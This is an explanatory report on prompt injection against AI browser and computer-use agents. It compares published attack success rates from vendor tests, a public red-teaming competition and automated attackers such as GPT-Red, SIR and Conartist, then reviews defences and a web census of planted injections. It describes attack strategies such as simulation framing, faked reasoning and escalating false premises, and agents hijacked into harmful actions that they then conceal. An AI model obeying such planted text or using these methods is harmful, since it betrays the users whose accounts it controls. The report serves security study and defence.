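In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks that the model encountered succeeded. The extension's original safeguards lowered that rate only to 7.6%, but improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk. The 1.4% is a share of individual attacks, so the share of environments in which at least one of the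 100 attempts worked must have been at least as high, and was probably much higher.

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, reports that no attack in the company's original evaluation succeeded against its three newest models, even without additional safeguards. That test had become too easy, so Anthropic replaced it with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

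| Published | Model | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude, version not given | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | Same | 3.8% | 0% |

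The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how much a success rate depends on the attacks. Both rows are for the same model with the best safeguards available in November 2025, but the rate rose from 1.4% to 16.7%. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading method, which may explain part of the difference. The safeguards did much less against the new attacks, lowering the rate by about one percentage point.

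Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.5 against the same attacks, so the newer model is more resistant. Its 0% attack success rate also depends on a classifier that checks each action against the user's request before the browser carries it out. With the same protection, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against another new model, Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic considered low-severity. Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing how Opus 5 responded.

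### A competition with 464 attackers

In all of these tests, Anthropic decided which attacks to use. The security company Gray Swan instead invited the public to attack models from several companies, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and several other developers also helped prepare it. Participants saw invented names for the models, so they could not deliberately go easy on one company's product.

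The competition had 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents with fixed tools, 15 involved programming agents and 8 involved computer use. In the computer-use scenarios, the agent worked from screenshots of simple web pages that the organisers had built, such as a booking system or a page for approving requests. The attacker's text appeared in a sidebar, an advertisement or another place that an outsider might control.

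Each scenario began partway through a task. The participant could read the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to cause, and filled in one gap in the material the agent was about to read. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could use its tools several times. The harmful action always resembled the user's task. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about an important contract deadline as read, so the user would miss it.

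To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and then give a final answer that hid what had happened. Dziemian and colleagues required the concealment because most users read only the final answer, and the full record of an agent's actions is too long for them to check. A program determined whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then graded the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it gave any sign of the attack. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

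The requirement makes the published rates much lower than a count of harmful actions would be. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives an overall rate of 8.5%, the highest in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%. It carried out the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts, but its answer met the other criteria in only about a quarter of those cases. In the rest, the user might have noticed something wrong, though often too late to prevent the action.

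Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of ideas. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded on Gemini almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

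They call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. A real attacker would rarely see the user's conversation or know which tools the agent had, and Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. But a real attacker may have advantages that the participants lacked, such as building up an attack over several turns, so the bound applies only to the kind of attack tested.

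### Whether a screen makes an agent easier to mislead

Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents with fixed tools, 3.13% against computer-use agents and 2.51% against programming agents. Computer-use agents did better than agents with fixed tools, which is evidence against the idea that controlling a computer makes a model much more likely to obey injected text.

The three averages cover different models, however. Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's SecAlign 70B can't process images, so participants attacked them in the other two settings but not in computer use. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, and participants beat DeepSeek in every scenario it faced. Leaving out such weak models probably made the average for computer use look better.

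Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem. Of the ten models that could process images, eight were most vulnerable in the scenarios with fixed tools. The other two did worst at computer use:

- Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts at computer use and 8.9% with fixed tools.
- Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 1.1% of attempts at computer use and 0.6% with fixed tools.

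Dziemian and colleagues name only Opus 4.5 as an exception, although their figures show a larger gap for Gemini. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the competition and Gemini was the least, so strong general resistance did not guarantee equal resistance when a model was using a screen.

There were too many attempts for chance to explain the ranking of the three settings, but the choice of scenarios could explain it. Eight simple web pages cover little of what people do on a computer. The organisers built the programming scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and they suggest that the rate in that setting may be low because these records resemble the material that developers use in safety training.

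Anthropic's own tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a much wider gap between programming and computer use. According to VentureBeat's account of the model's February 2026 system card, an attack in a restricted programming environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Some models obey injected text more readily when it reaches them through a screen, but most in the competition did not, so the results do not support a general rule. Computer control could still be more dangerous for the other reasons in the original argument, because such an agent reads more text from strangers and can use more of the user's accounts. The competition could not test this, because it put the attacker's text in front of every agent and fixed the harmful action in advance.

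### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model from the competition and on two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

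An attacker who gets past the most resistant model can therefore expect the same text to work on many others. Practising on a weak model that anyone can download is much less useful for attacking the strongest ones. These findings partly support the premise that one planted text can reach many agents. The attacker would not need to know which model a visitor's agent uses, but would need an unusually good attack.

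Some attacks were also easy to adapt to new tasks. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Texts that imitated the model's reasoning had the highest success rate of any strategy, at 4.3%. Most of the models ran with reasoning mode off, so this strategy might work differently on models in everyday use.

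A rate such as 0.5% is an average over every attempt, including the first drafts of people who were still learning how to attack a model. When the researchers repeated successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker can discard hundreds of failed drafts and publish only the one that works. A user whose agent then encounters that text, in a situation like the one it was written for, faces a much higher risk than 0.5%.

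### OpenAI's trained attacker

Human attackers are expensive, and developers can't hire thousands of them for every new model. OpenAI had already trained a model to attack its Atlas browser. In July 2026 its researchers described a much larger effort. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model by having it compete against models that were learning to resist. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the same stage of training for one of its main models. Each round works as follows:

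1. The system selects an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web, and a place that an outsider could plausibly edit, such as one search result or the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, for example to make the defending model leak private data. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text at the chosen place.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the defending model. It sometimes sees a full record of the response, and can revise the attack and try again.
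4. The system puts the final version into the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack obeys the rules and reaches its goal. The defending model earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
5. Both models learn from the outcome, and another round begins.

When GPT-Red trained against only one defending model, it tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. The researchers therefore trained it against many different defenders, which forced it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, the OpenAI model released that summer.

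In some of the training tasks, the defending model used a computer by working from screenshots. GPT-Red could change only a marked region of a web page, such as a banner advertisement or a user's comment. It had to submit its attack as a picture, which it made with an image generator, and it could adjust the picture's layout and wording after seeing how the defender reacted.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human participants had. GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

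GPT-5.6 resisted attacks much better than its predecessors. In scenarios from the competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against it, even without the filters that protect OpenAI's products. It also resisted all the human attacks from the competition that OpenAI tried, including one that was graded as a success until the company's reviewers corrected the mistake.

The results were much worse in tests that OpenAI had deliberately made harder. These used strong attacks, datasets and one whole type of task that the researchers had excluded from GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Wallace and colleagues note that unclear cases and grading errors can keep any model from a perfect score, so the true share of successful attacks may be somewhat lower than these scores indicate. But the gap between these tests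 and the 4% result suggests that GPT-5.6 is less safe against unfamiliar attacks than its best figures imply.

None of these figures separately measures the success of attacks through screenshots. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has been trained less on images than on text. The human attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted also targeted agents with fixed tools. The evidence that GPT-5.6 is safer when it operates a computer is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is safer in general.

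OpenAI also evaluated its own models. It built the attacker, trained the defender, chose the tests and decided what counted as a success. It published the unfavourable results along with the good ones, which makes the paper more credible. Even so, a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's methods, and other attackers use different ones.

A test designed by Gray Swan gives some reason for that concern. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its results from the system card for Claude Opus 5. Attackers with up to 15 attempts beat the most capable version of GPT-5.6 in 20.0% of cases and the older GPT-5.5 in 20.8%. OpenAI had reported clear progress with each new version, but these two rates are almost the same. They are compatible with OpenAI's own figures, since 20% within 15 attempts could mean only 1 or 2% per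 attempt. Anthropic published the comparison and competes with OpenAI, so this evidence isn't neutral either.

### Attackers that learn from refusals

Researchers outside the large AI companies have also built automated attackers and tested them on computer-use agents. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 50 cases from the benchmark by Liao and colleagues. In these cases, the agent read a forum thread while working on a virtual computer, and the attacker could write a comment in the thread. An attack counted as successful only if the agent harmed the computer and also completed the user's task, so that the user would have less reason to suspect anything.

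SIR uses one language model both to write the comment and to study why an attack failed. If the agent refused, the model tries to identify which feature of the comment led to the refusal. It writes the answer up as short, general advice in plain English and adds it to a shared library, which later attacks draw on, including attacks on other tasks. SIR does not train the attacker or the target any further.

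SIR had up to ten attempts at each case:

| Target | The benchmark's fixed attack | SIR without learning | SIR with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

A developer who tested Gemini 3.5 Flash only with the fixed attack might have concluded that it was safe. Comparing the last two columns is the fairest way to measure what the attacker gained by learning, because both versions of SIR had ten attempts. Learning more than doubled the success rate on the two newer models.

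Lessons from attacks on one model also helped against others. Xiong and colleagues took two lessons that SIR had derived from Opus 4.6's refusals and gave them, one at a time, to an attacker facing the other models. One lesson raised the success rate on Gemini from 8% to 18%. In a separate experiment on 50 new cases, the full library of lessons raised the rate on Gemini from 6% to 26%, even though the attacker had only one attempt and could not learn anything more.

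These experiments are small. The 24% for Opus 4.8 is 12 cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 37%. SIR also had access to the agent's screen, its actions and any explanation it gave, none of which a criminal would normally see on a victim's computer. But anyone can pay to use these models, so a criminal could practise on their own agent and then use what they learned against other people's.

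*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds its attacker around that division. The attacker tests strategies on an agent it can observe, then reuses the most successful ones where it can't. It first plants a false but plausible fact about the user's task, rather than asking directly for something harmful. Later text builds on that fact until the harmful step seems necessary to finish the task. If the agent begins to investigate, Conartist adapts the story to what the agent checks.

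In 24 forum cases from the same benchmark, agents worked through a graphical interface. Conartist succeeded in 54.17% of them on the first attempt and 66.67% within three. Another test used 576 cases on OpenClaw, an agent that mainly uses tools instead of a screen. Within three attempts, Conartist succeeded in 32.12% of them against Qwen3.5-Plus, 21.35% against GPT-5.4 and 17.19% against Claude Haiku 5.5. The tasks and the attacker's goals also differed between the two tests, so the higher rate with a graphical interface doesn't show that screens are more dangerous.

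SIR's and Conartist's results can't show which is the better attacker. Each team also tested its own adaptation of an older method called MUZZLE. It succeeded in 6 to 14% of cases in SIR's experiments and 37.5% in Conartist's, although both used forum cases from the same benchmark. The choice of cases and target models evidently made a large difference.

Both studies show that an agent's resistance to a fixed text is a poor measure of its resistance to an attacker who can revise the text. SIR's results also suggest that Anthropic's models are becoming harder to attack. SIR succeeded against Opus 4.8 less than half as often as against Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three months earlier.

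### What recent system cards report

Some system cards for new models now include much lower figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in the 129 scenarios described in the Opus 5 card of July 2026. The card also includes results from Gray Swan's test, which is not specific to computer use. In that test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. Attacks on Muse Spark, the best model from another company, succeeded in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts.

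Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, attackers could be able to succeed in about 2% of all scenarios and still have a reasonable chance of failing in all 129. Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they weren't a random sample. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 had already shown that a model can do well in one test and badly in the next.

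Attack success rates against Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, vary widely between tests. Anthropic reports on a help page that a combination of known attack techniques succeeded less than 0.08% of the time against the Chrome extension with its safeguards. In Gray Swan's test, as Schneier quotes it, the rate was 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% within 15. SIR succeeded in 24% of its cases within ten attempts.

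These figures are compatible because they come from different tests. Anthropic measured a complete product against attacks it already knew. SIR attacked a desktop agent outside that product, using new text for each attempt and a user request that suited the attack. Anthropic's figure is closer to the everyday risk that users of the extension face from familiar attacks, while SIR's result is more relevant to a company that builds its own desktop agent on the same model. SIR did not test Opus 5, so Anthropic's low figures for that model have not been checked in the same way.

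### What repeated attempts add up to

In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. For 1,000 attempts it is about 99%.

Published attack success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than this formula predicts. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts with especially strong attacks. The table compares several such results with the prediction for independent attempts.

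| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's earlier test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Same | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's later test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, same test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

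The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks on a model never work in half of all scenarios and work 9.4% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is then 4.7%, the same as for Opus 4.5. After 100 attempts at each scenario, an attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all of the vulnerable ones and none of the others, so the total stops at about 50%. The real pattern is less tidy, but competition participants never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

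Attempts also depend on one another because attackers learn from their failures, as SIR's results show. This raises the total, while the hard scenarios lower it. The defender can also learn, and may block the attacker or train the model on the failed texts before an attack succeeds.

The formula is even less suitable for text planted on a public web page. If 1,000 people's agents read the same comment and many use the same model, the 1,000 attempts are not independent. The comment may fail against nearly all of them or succeed against hundreds in a day, depending on how reliably the model detects it as an attack. An attacker who has tested the comment privately will know which outcome to expect before posting it.

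In some tests, safeguards lower the success rate over many attempts less than they lower it for a single attempt. With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface still succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, compared with 78.6% without them. Only a user singled out by an attacker is likely to face that many attempts.

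## Defences outside the model, and what they cost

Training makes models more resistant to prompt injection, but no developer has shown that it stops every attack. Developers therefore also limit what the agent can read, access and do. These limits can hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, but they prevent the agent from doing some of what its user wants.

### Meta's Rule of Two

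Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this trade into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. But "change things" also covers deleting files and buying goods, so the rule addresses sabotage and fraud as well as theft.

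Meta's examples show what an agent gives up. A research assistant can read any website and fill in forms if its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A travel assistant can combine web searches with the user's private details, but it must ask before every reservation or payment. It also can't open web addresses it has composed itself, because they could carry private data to an attacker. A programming agent with access to a company's systems can work without interruption if it reads only material from approved authors.

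A browser agent in the user's everyday browser has all three properties from the start, so Meta's rule requires supervision. Meta acknowledges this requirement is a poor fit for some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background. It also says the rule does not prevent less serious results of an injection, such as a false answer.

### Sandboxes and separate accounts

A sandbox protects whatever the user keeps outside it. An attacker who repeats Rehberger's attack on an agent in an empty container gains a machine with no private files, and the user can remove the attacker's program by deleting the container. Meta's description of an injection against such an agent as having no meaningful impact is too strong if the container has open internet access, because the attacker could use it to send spam or attack other computers. The attacker can also corrupt the agent's work, for example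 by having it recommend a fraudulent shop.

This protection leaves the user to do everything that requires a login. Separate accounts reduce that work. A user can give the agent its own mailbox and forward only the messages a task needs, or give it a payment card with a low limit. An attacker can then reach only those messages or that sum. But the user has to work out in advance what the agent will need, and the agent can't search years of old email for a missing booking number.

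### Limits on sites and network access

Developers can also restrict a logged-in agent to the websites that its task involves. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google does this in Chrome. Chrome also hides embedded content that comes from unrelated sites, and a separate model, which never reads web content, checks each action.

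A limit like this would probably have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, in which a request to summarise a Reddit thread led the assistant to the user's Gmail. It would not have stopped the theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated within Instagram, because the attacker and the private messages were on the same site. It also protects less as tasks involve more sites, since a user who wants an agent to compare ten shops and email the result has to give it access to all ten shops and the mailbox.

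A more precise rule might let an agent read a user's orders but not cancel them. Such a rule is hard to enforce on clicks, because a click has no fixed meaning. *ceLLMate* (2025) instead checks the requests the browser sends to a website, because these carry out the operation. The method works with any browser agent, but someone has to write the rules. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that the method is hard to extend to desktop agents, because desktop programs have no comparable layer of requests to check.

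### Confirmation and supervision

A confirmation request can stop a payment or a deletion if the user reads it and notices the problem. In tests by Liao and colleagues, much of Operator's safety depended on such a user. Confirmation also fails when the developer has misjudged which actions are risky. Rehberger, for example, could steal data from Operator because it hardly ever asked for confirmation before typing.

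Asking for approval more often would close some of these gaps, but people who have to approve many harmless actions tend to stop reading the requests. Meta lists blind approval as one way an agent that satisfies Meta's rule can still fail.

Supervision, as in OpenAI's Watch Mode, requires the user to watch the agent while it is on a sensitive page, such as a banking site. This can prevent harm that builds up over several visible steps, but it is less useful against a fast attack like the one that took over a PC through Comet in about five seconds. It also uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

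Developers have to decide which pages count as sensitive. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report on consumer AI, which found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. Watching only the financial accounts would leave email unwatched, though many other services send their login codes there.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

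A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks what the agent reads for injections or checks its actions for signs of them. It has very little downside for the user unless it blocks something harmless.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether 12 published defences of this kind withstand adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with automated methods that revised each attempt, and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

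Four of the 12 defences were filters. An automated attacker got past three of them in more than 90% of cases and past the fourth in 71%. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many ordinary messages. Two other defences changed only how the agent received its instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these, a fixed set of attack texts succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time.

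After each attempt, Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the filter's confidence score and told it whether the filter had raised an alarm. A criminal could get the same information by practising on a copy of any publicly released filter. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results mainly show that a developer can't rely on a filter to stop a determined attacker, or on a fixed set of attacks to prove that a filter works.

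Filters also have to stop an attack before it does harm. In October 2026, TechRadar reported on an attack by Salt Labs researchers against Manus, an AI agent that can connect to services such as Gmail. When the researchers sent an email containing hidden instructions, Manus warned the user, but Salt Labs concluded that the agent had started to follow the instructions before a safety mechanism interrupted it. When they disguised the instructions, Manus ran their code and warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test and ran on a server, and the flaw has since been fixed. A warning that comes after the code has run helps the user investigate the attack but can't undo a theft.

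### A planner that never reads the content

Another group of designs assumes that filters will miss some injections, and prevents text from strangers from adding steps to the agent's task. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to the address in Anna's latest email:

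1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Anna's latest email, extracts the address and sends the notes there.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't carry out any instructions it finds.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. It marks the address as coming from an email.
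4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its rules. One rule might be that notes can go only to people who attended the meeting. If the address breaks that rule, the interpreter blocks the message.

An instruction in the email to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. An attacker could still supply a false address, so CaMeL tracks where data came from. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with fixed tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks.

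Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop CaMeL, did not include it or similar designs among their 12 targets. Their study therefore provides no evidence about how well these designs resist attack.

Even with CaMeL, untrusted data can still affect which option a program takes when the program contains a choice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, calls this "branch steering". For example, a program that books the hotel with the best reviews will book the wrong one if the reviews are fake.

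Some tasks are also impossible under this design. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. The agent can't plan the steps before it reads the email, and if the email determines the steps, anyone who can fake an email from the boss can determine them too.

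### Why the screen makes planning harder

CaMeL's planner can write a program in advance because each tool has a known, fixed effect, such as sending an email. The effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, so the planner would need the screen's contents as input, and these may include an attacker's text. CaMeL's rules about data are also difficult to apply to clicks, because the interpreter can't determine what a click will do from its position.

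Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents by having the planner write the whole plan before the agent looks at anything. The plan includes branches for many possible screens, in case a cookie notice appears, the browser is already open or a click misses. A second model looks at the screen, answers the questions in the plan and finds the buttons. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

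The protection made the agent much less useful. Foerster and colleagues tested it on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the higher rate in practice would require someone to pick out the successful attempt, and on a real website repeated attempts could make duplicate bookings.

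Attackers could still mislead the model that looked at the screen. In one test, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to an attacker's website. Checks by additional models either failed to stop such attacks reliably or interfered with ordinary tasks. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) made the same system click in the wrong place while it followed its plan correctly. When asked to upvote a forum post, it downvoted a different post in four of five runs.

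### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

Nikolić and colleagues let the agent see the page but replace text from strangers with labelled blanks, such as "review" or "advertisement". The agent can still use the menus and buttons and adjust to what happens. If it needs information from the hidden text, it asks a separate model, which can reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can make the reply wrong but can't fit a new instruction into it.

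On ten websites the researchers built, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking raised the cost per task by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and type of task. None of the attacks succeeded in a strengthened version of *WASP*, the benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues.

The restriction on replies is a serious limit, because an agent often has to copy text, such as an address from an email. Nikolić and colleagues allow this only if the user approves the text. Choudhary and colleagues found a way to copy text without asking the user. At each step, their agent writes a small program before the hidden text is read. The program might copy a customer's review into the "Description" field of a form. The review determines what is typed, but not which field it goes in. The model that finds the field on the screen doesn't see the review either, which is meant to prevent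 the kind of error that caused the wrong vote.

Choudhary and colleagues ran this system on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark made of copied websites. It completed 53.6% of them, compared with 55.1% for an agent without protection and 13.2% for the system by Foerster and colleagues. The 13.2% is about a quarter of the unprotected agent's rate, close to the 28% that Foerster and colleagues had measured on first attempts. The new system took about seven minutes per task, three times as long as the unprotected agent. Choudhary and colleagues did not measure its resistance to attacks. They give a mathematical proof that it is secure, but the proof assumes that all untrusted content is labelled correctly.

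Someone has to supply those labels. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules to label each of three large websites, and showed that a language model could work out many of the labels from a page's structure. They assume the site's owner is honest. Masking therefore protects a user from a malicious review on a shopping site, but not from a page that the attacker published himself, like Rehberger's. Both teams tested their systems only in a browser.

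### Replacing the screen with a list of functions

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that most web tasks don't need an agent that reads the page to decide each step. It found that an agent could plan every WebArena task in advance, and that 81% of the tasks would need no language model while the plan was running. WebArena has no tasks like following instructions in an email from the user's boss, so these figures probably overstate how much everyday work an agent could plan this way. The main obstacle to this approach is that websites don't provide a complete list of functions with known effects.

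Chow and colleagues wrote such lists by hand for the WebArena sites. Their agent, Baya, uses the list to write a program before it opens the live website. Baya completed 77.8% of tasks, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only the browser. A third agent, which had the list but decided each step as it went, completed 66.7%, so about half the improvement came from the list. Attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time against the browser agent, 16.2% against the third agent and never against Baya.

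| System | What the planner sees | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Cost compared with an unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Only the user's request | 28% of those the unprotected agent could do; 57% within five attempts | No new steps possible by design, but some attacks misled the agent within its plan | 1.9 times the tokens |
| Nikolić and colleagues | The page without strangers' text | About as many as without protection | 0% | 1.05 to 1.84 times the price |
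| Choudhary and colleagues | The page without strangers' text | 53.6%, compared with 55.1% | Not measured | About 3 times as long |
| Chow and colleagues | The request and a list of the site's functions | 77.8%, compared with 55.1% | 0%, compared with 25.5% | About 5 times as long |

Baya avoids the problem of the screen without solving it. Someone would first have to build an interface for each program that can only be operated through a screen. Baya's 0% result also covers only attacks that add new actions. Chow and colleagues did not try to stop a dishonest seller from persuading the agent to buy a counterfeit.

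### Whether containment is enough

Sceptics of the prediction about computer control expect sandboxes and supervision to keep the harm small. Whether they are right depends on where the agent works. One agent might compare hotels in Lisbon from an empty sandbox and give the user a list, while another works in the user's logged-in browser, where it books the hotel, finds the confirmation email and saves the receipt.

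| Defence | Agent in an empty sandbox | Agent in a logged-in browser |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Protects the user's files and accounts, but the user has to make the booking | Can protect other files on the computer, but not the open accounts; removing the logins would prevent the agent from finding the email |
| Limits on sites | Can stop a hijacked machine from contacting an attacker, but may exclude small hotels' websites | Can block the user's bank, but has to allow the booking site and mailbox |
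| Confirmation and supervision | Adds little, because the agent can't spend money | Can stop a false payment, but interrupts the user and depends on their attention |
| Filters | Catch crude attacks, with some false alarms | The same, but a missed attack can do more damage |
| Masking or a fixed plan | Prevents new instructions from changing the task, but false reviews can still distort the list | Prevents the most serious attacks on correctly labeled sites, but makes the booking slower and excludes other sites |

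The sceptics are largely right about the agent in the sandbox. The worst likely result for users is a misleading list, and in exchange for the protection they spend a few minutes making the booking themselves. Containment fails for the agent in the browser because the accounts an attacker wants are inside the container. Masking offers the best combination of safety and usefulness in these tests, but it has not been tested on desktops or against dishonest site owners.

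The user could also divide the work between two agents. The sandboxed agent would read the search results, advertisements and reviews and produce a list of hotels. The browser agent would visit only the site of the hotel the user chose, and would ask before paying. The user would have to read the list and pass on only the hotel's name, because any other text copied from the list could carry an injection to the browser agent. The browser agent would still see the subject lines of strangers' emails when it searched the inbox for the confirmation.

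## How far real attackers have used it

Laboratory tests can't show how often criminals plant injections or how often an agent encounters one in ordinary use. Since late 2025, several groups have looked for injections on public web pages, on criminal forums and on users' computers. They found thousands, most of which target programs that collect web pages. No report names a victim who lost money or data through an agent that controls a screen.

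### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026, gives the most detailed count. It searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website).

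Many matches were false positives, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. After grouping similar matches and checking them by hand, the researchers kept 12,075 of 27,860. They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers and devices connected to the internet. Across all three sources, they found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

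Site owners had placed 78.4% of these injections. Another 20.1% were in material from outside contributors, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 1.4% were in comments and other posts by users, the route that Brave's attack on Comet and several of the benchmarks used. But Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so the true share in user posts is probably higher.

Most of the texts were near copies of one another. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one, an order to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. The researchers sorted the injections by aim, and some had more than one:

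| Aim | Injections | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the program that reads the page | 8,894 | Orders to produce nonsense; 157 contain commands, such as one to delete a database |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | A ban on using the page to train models |
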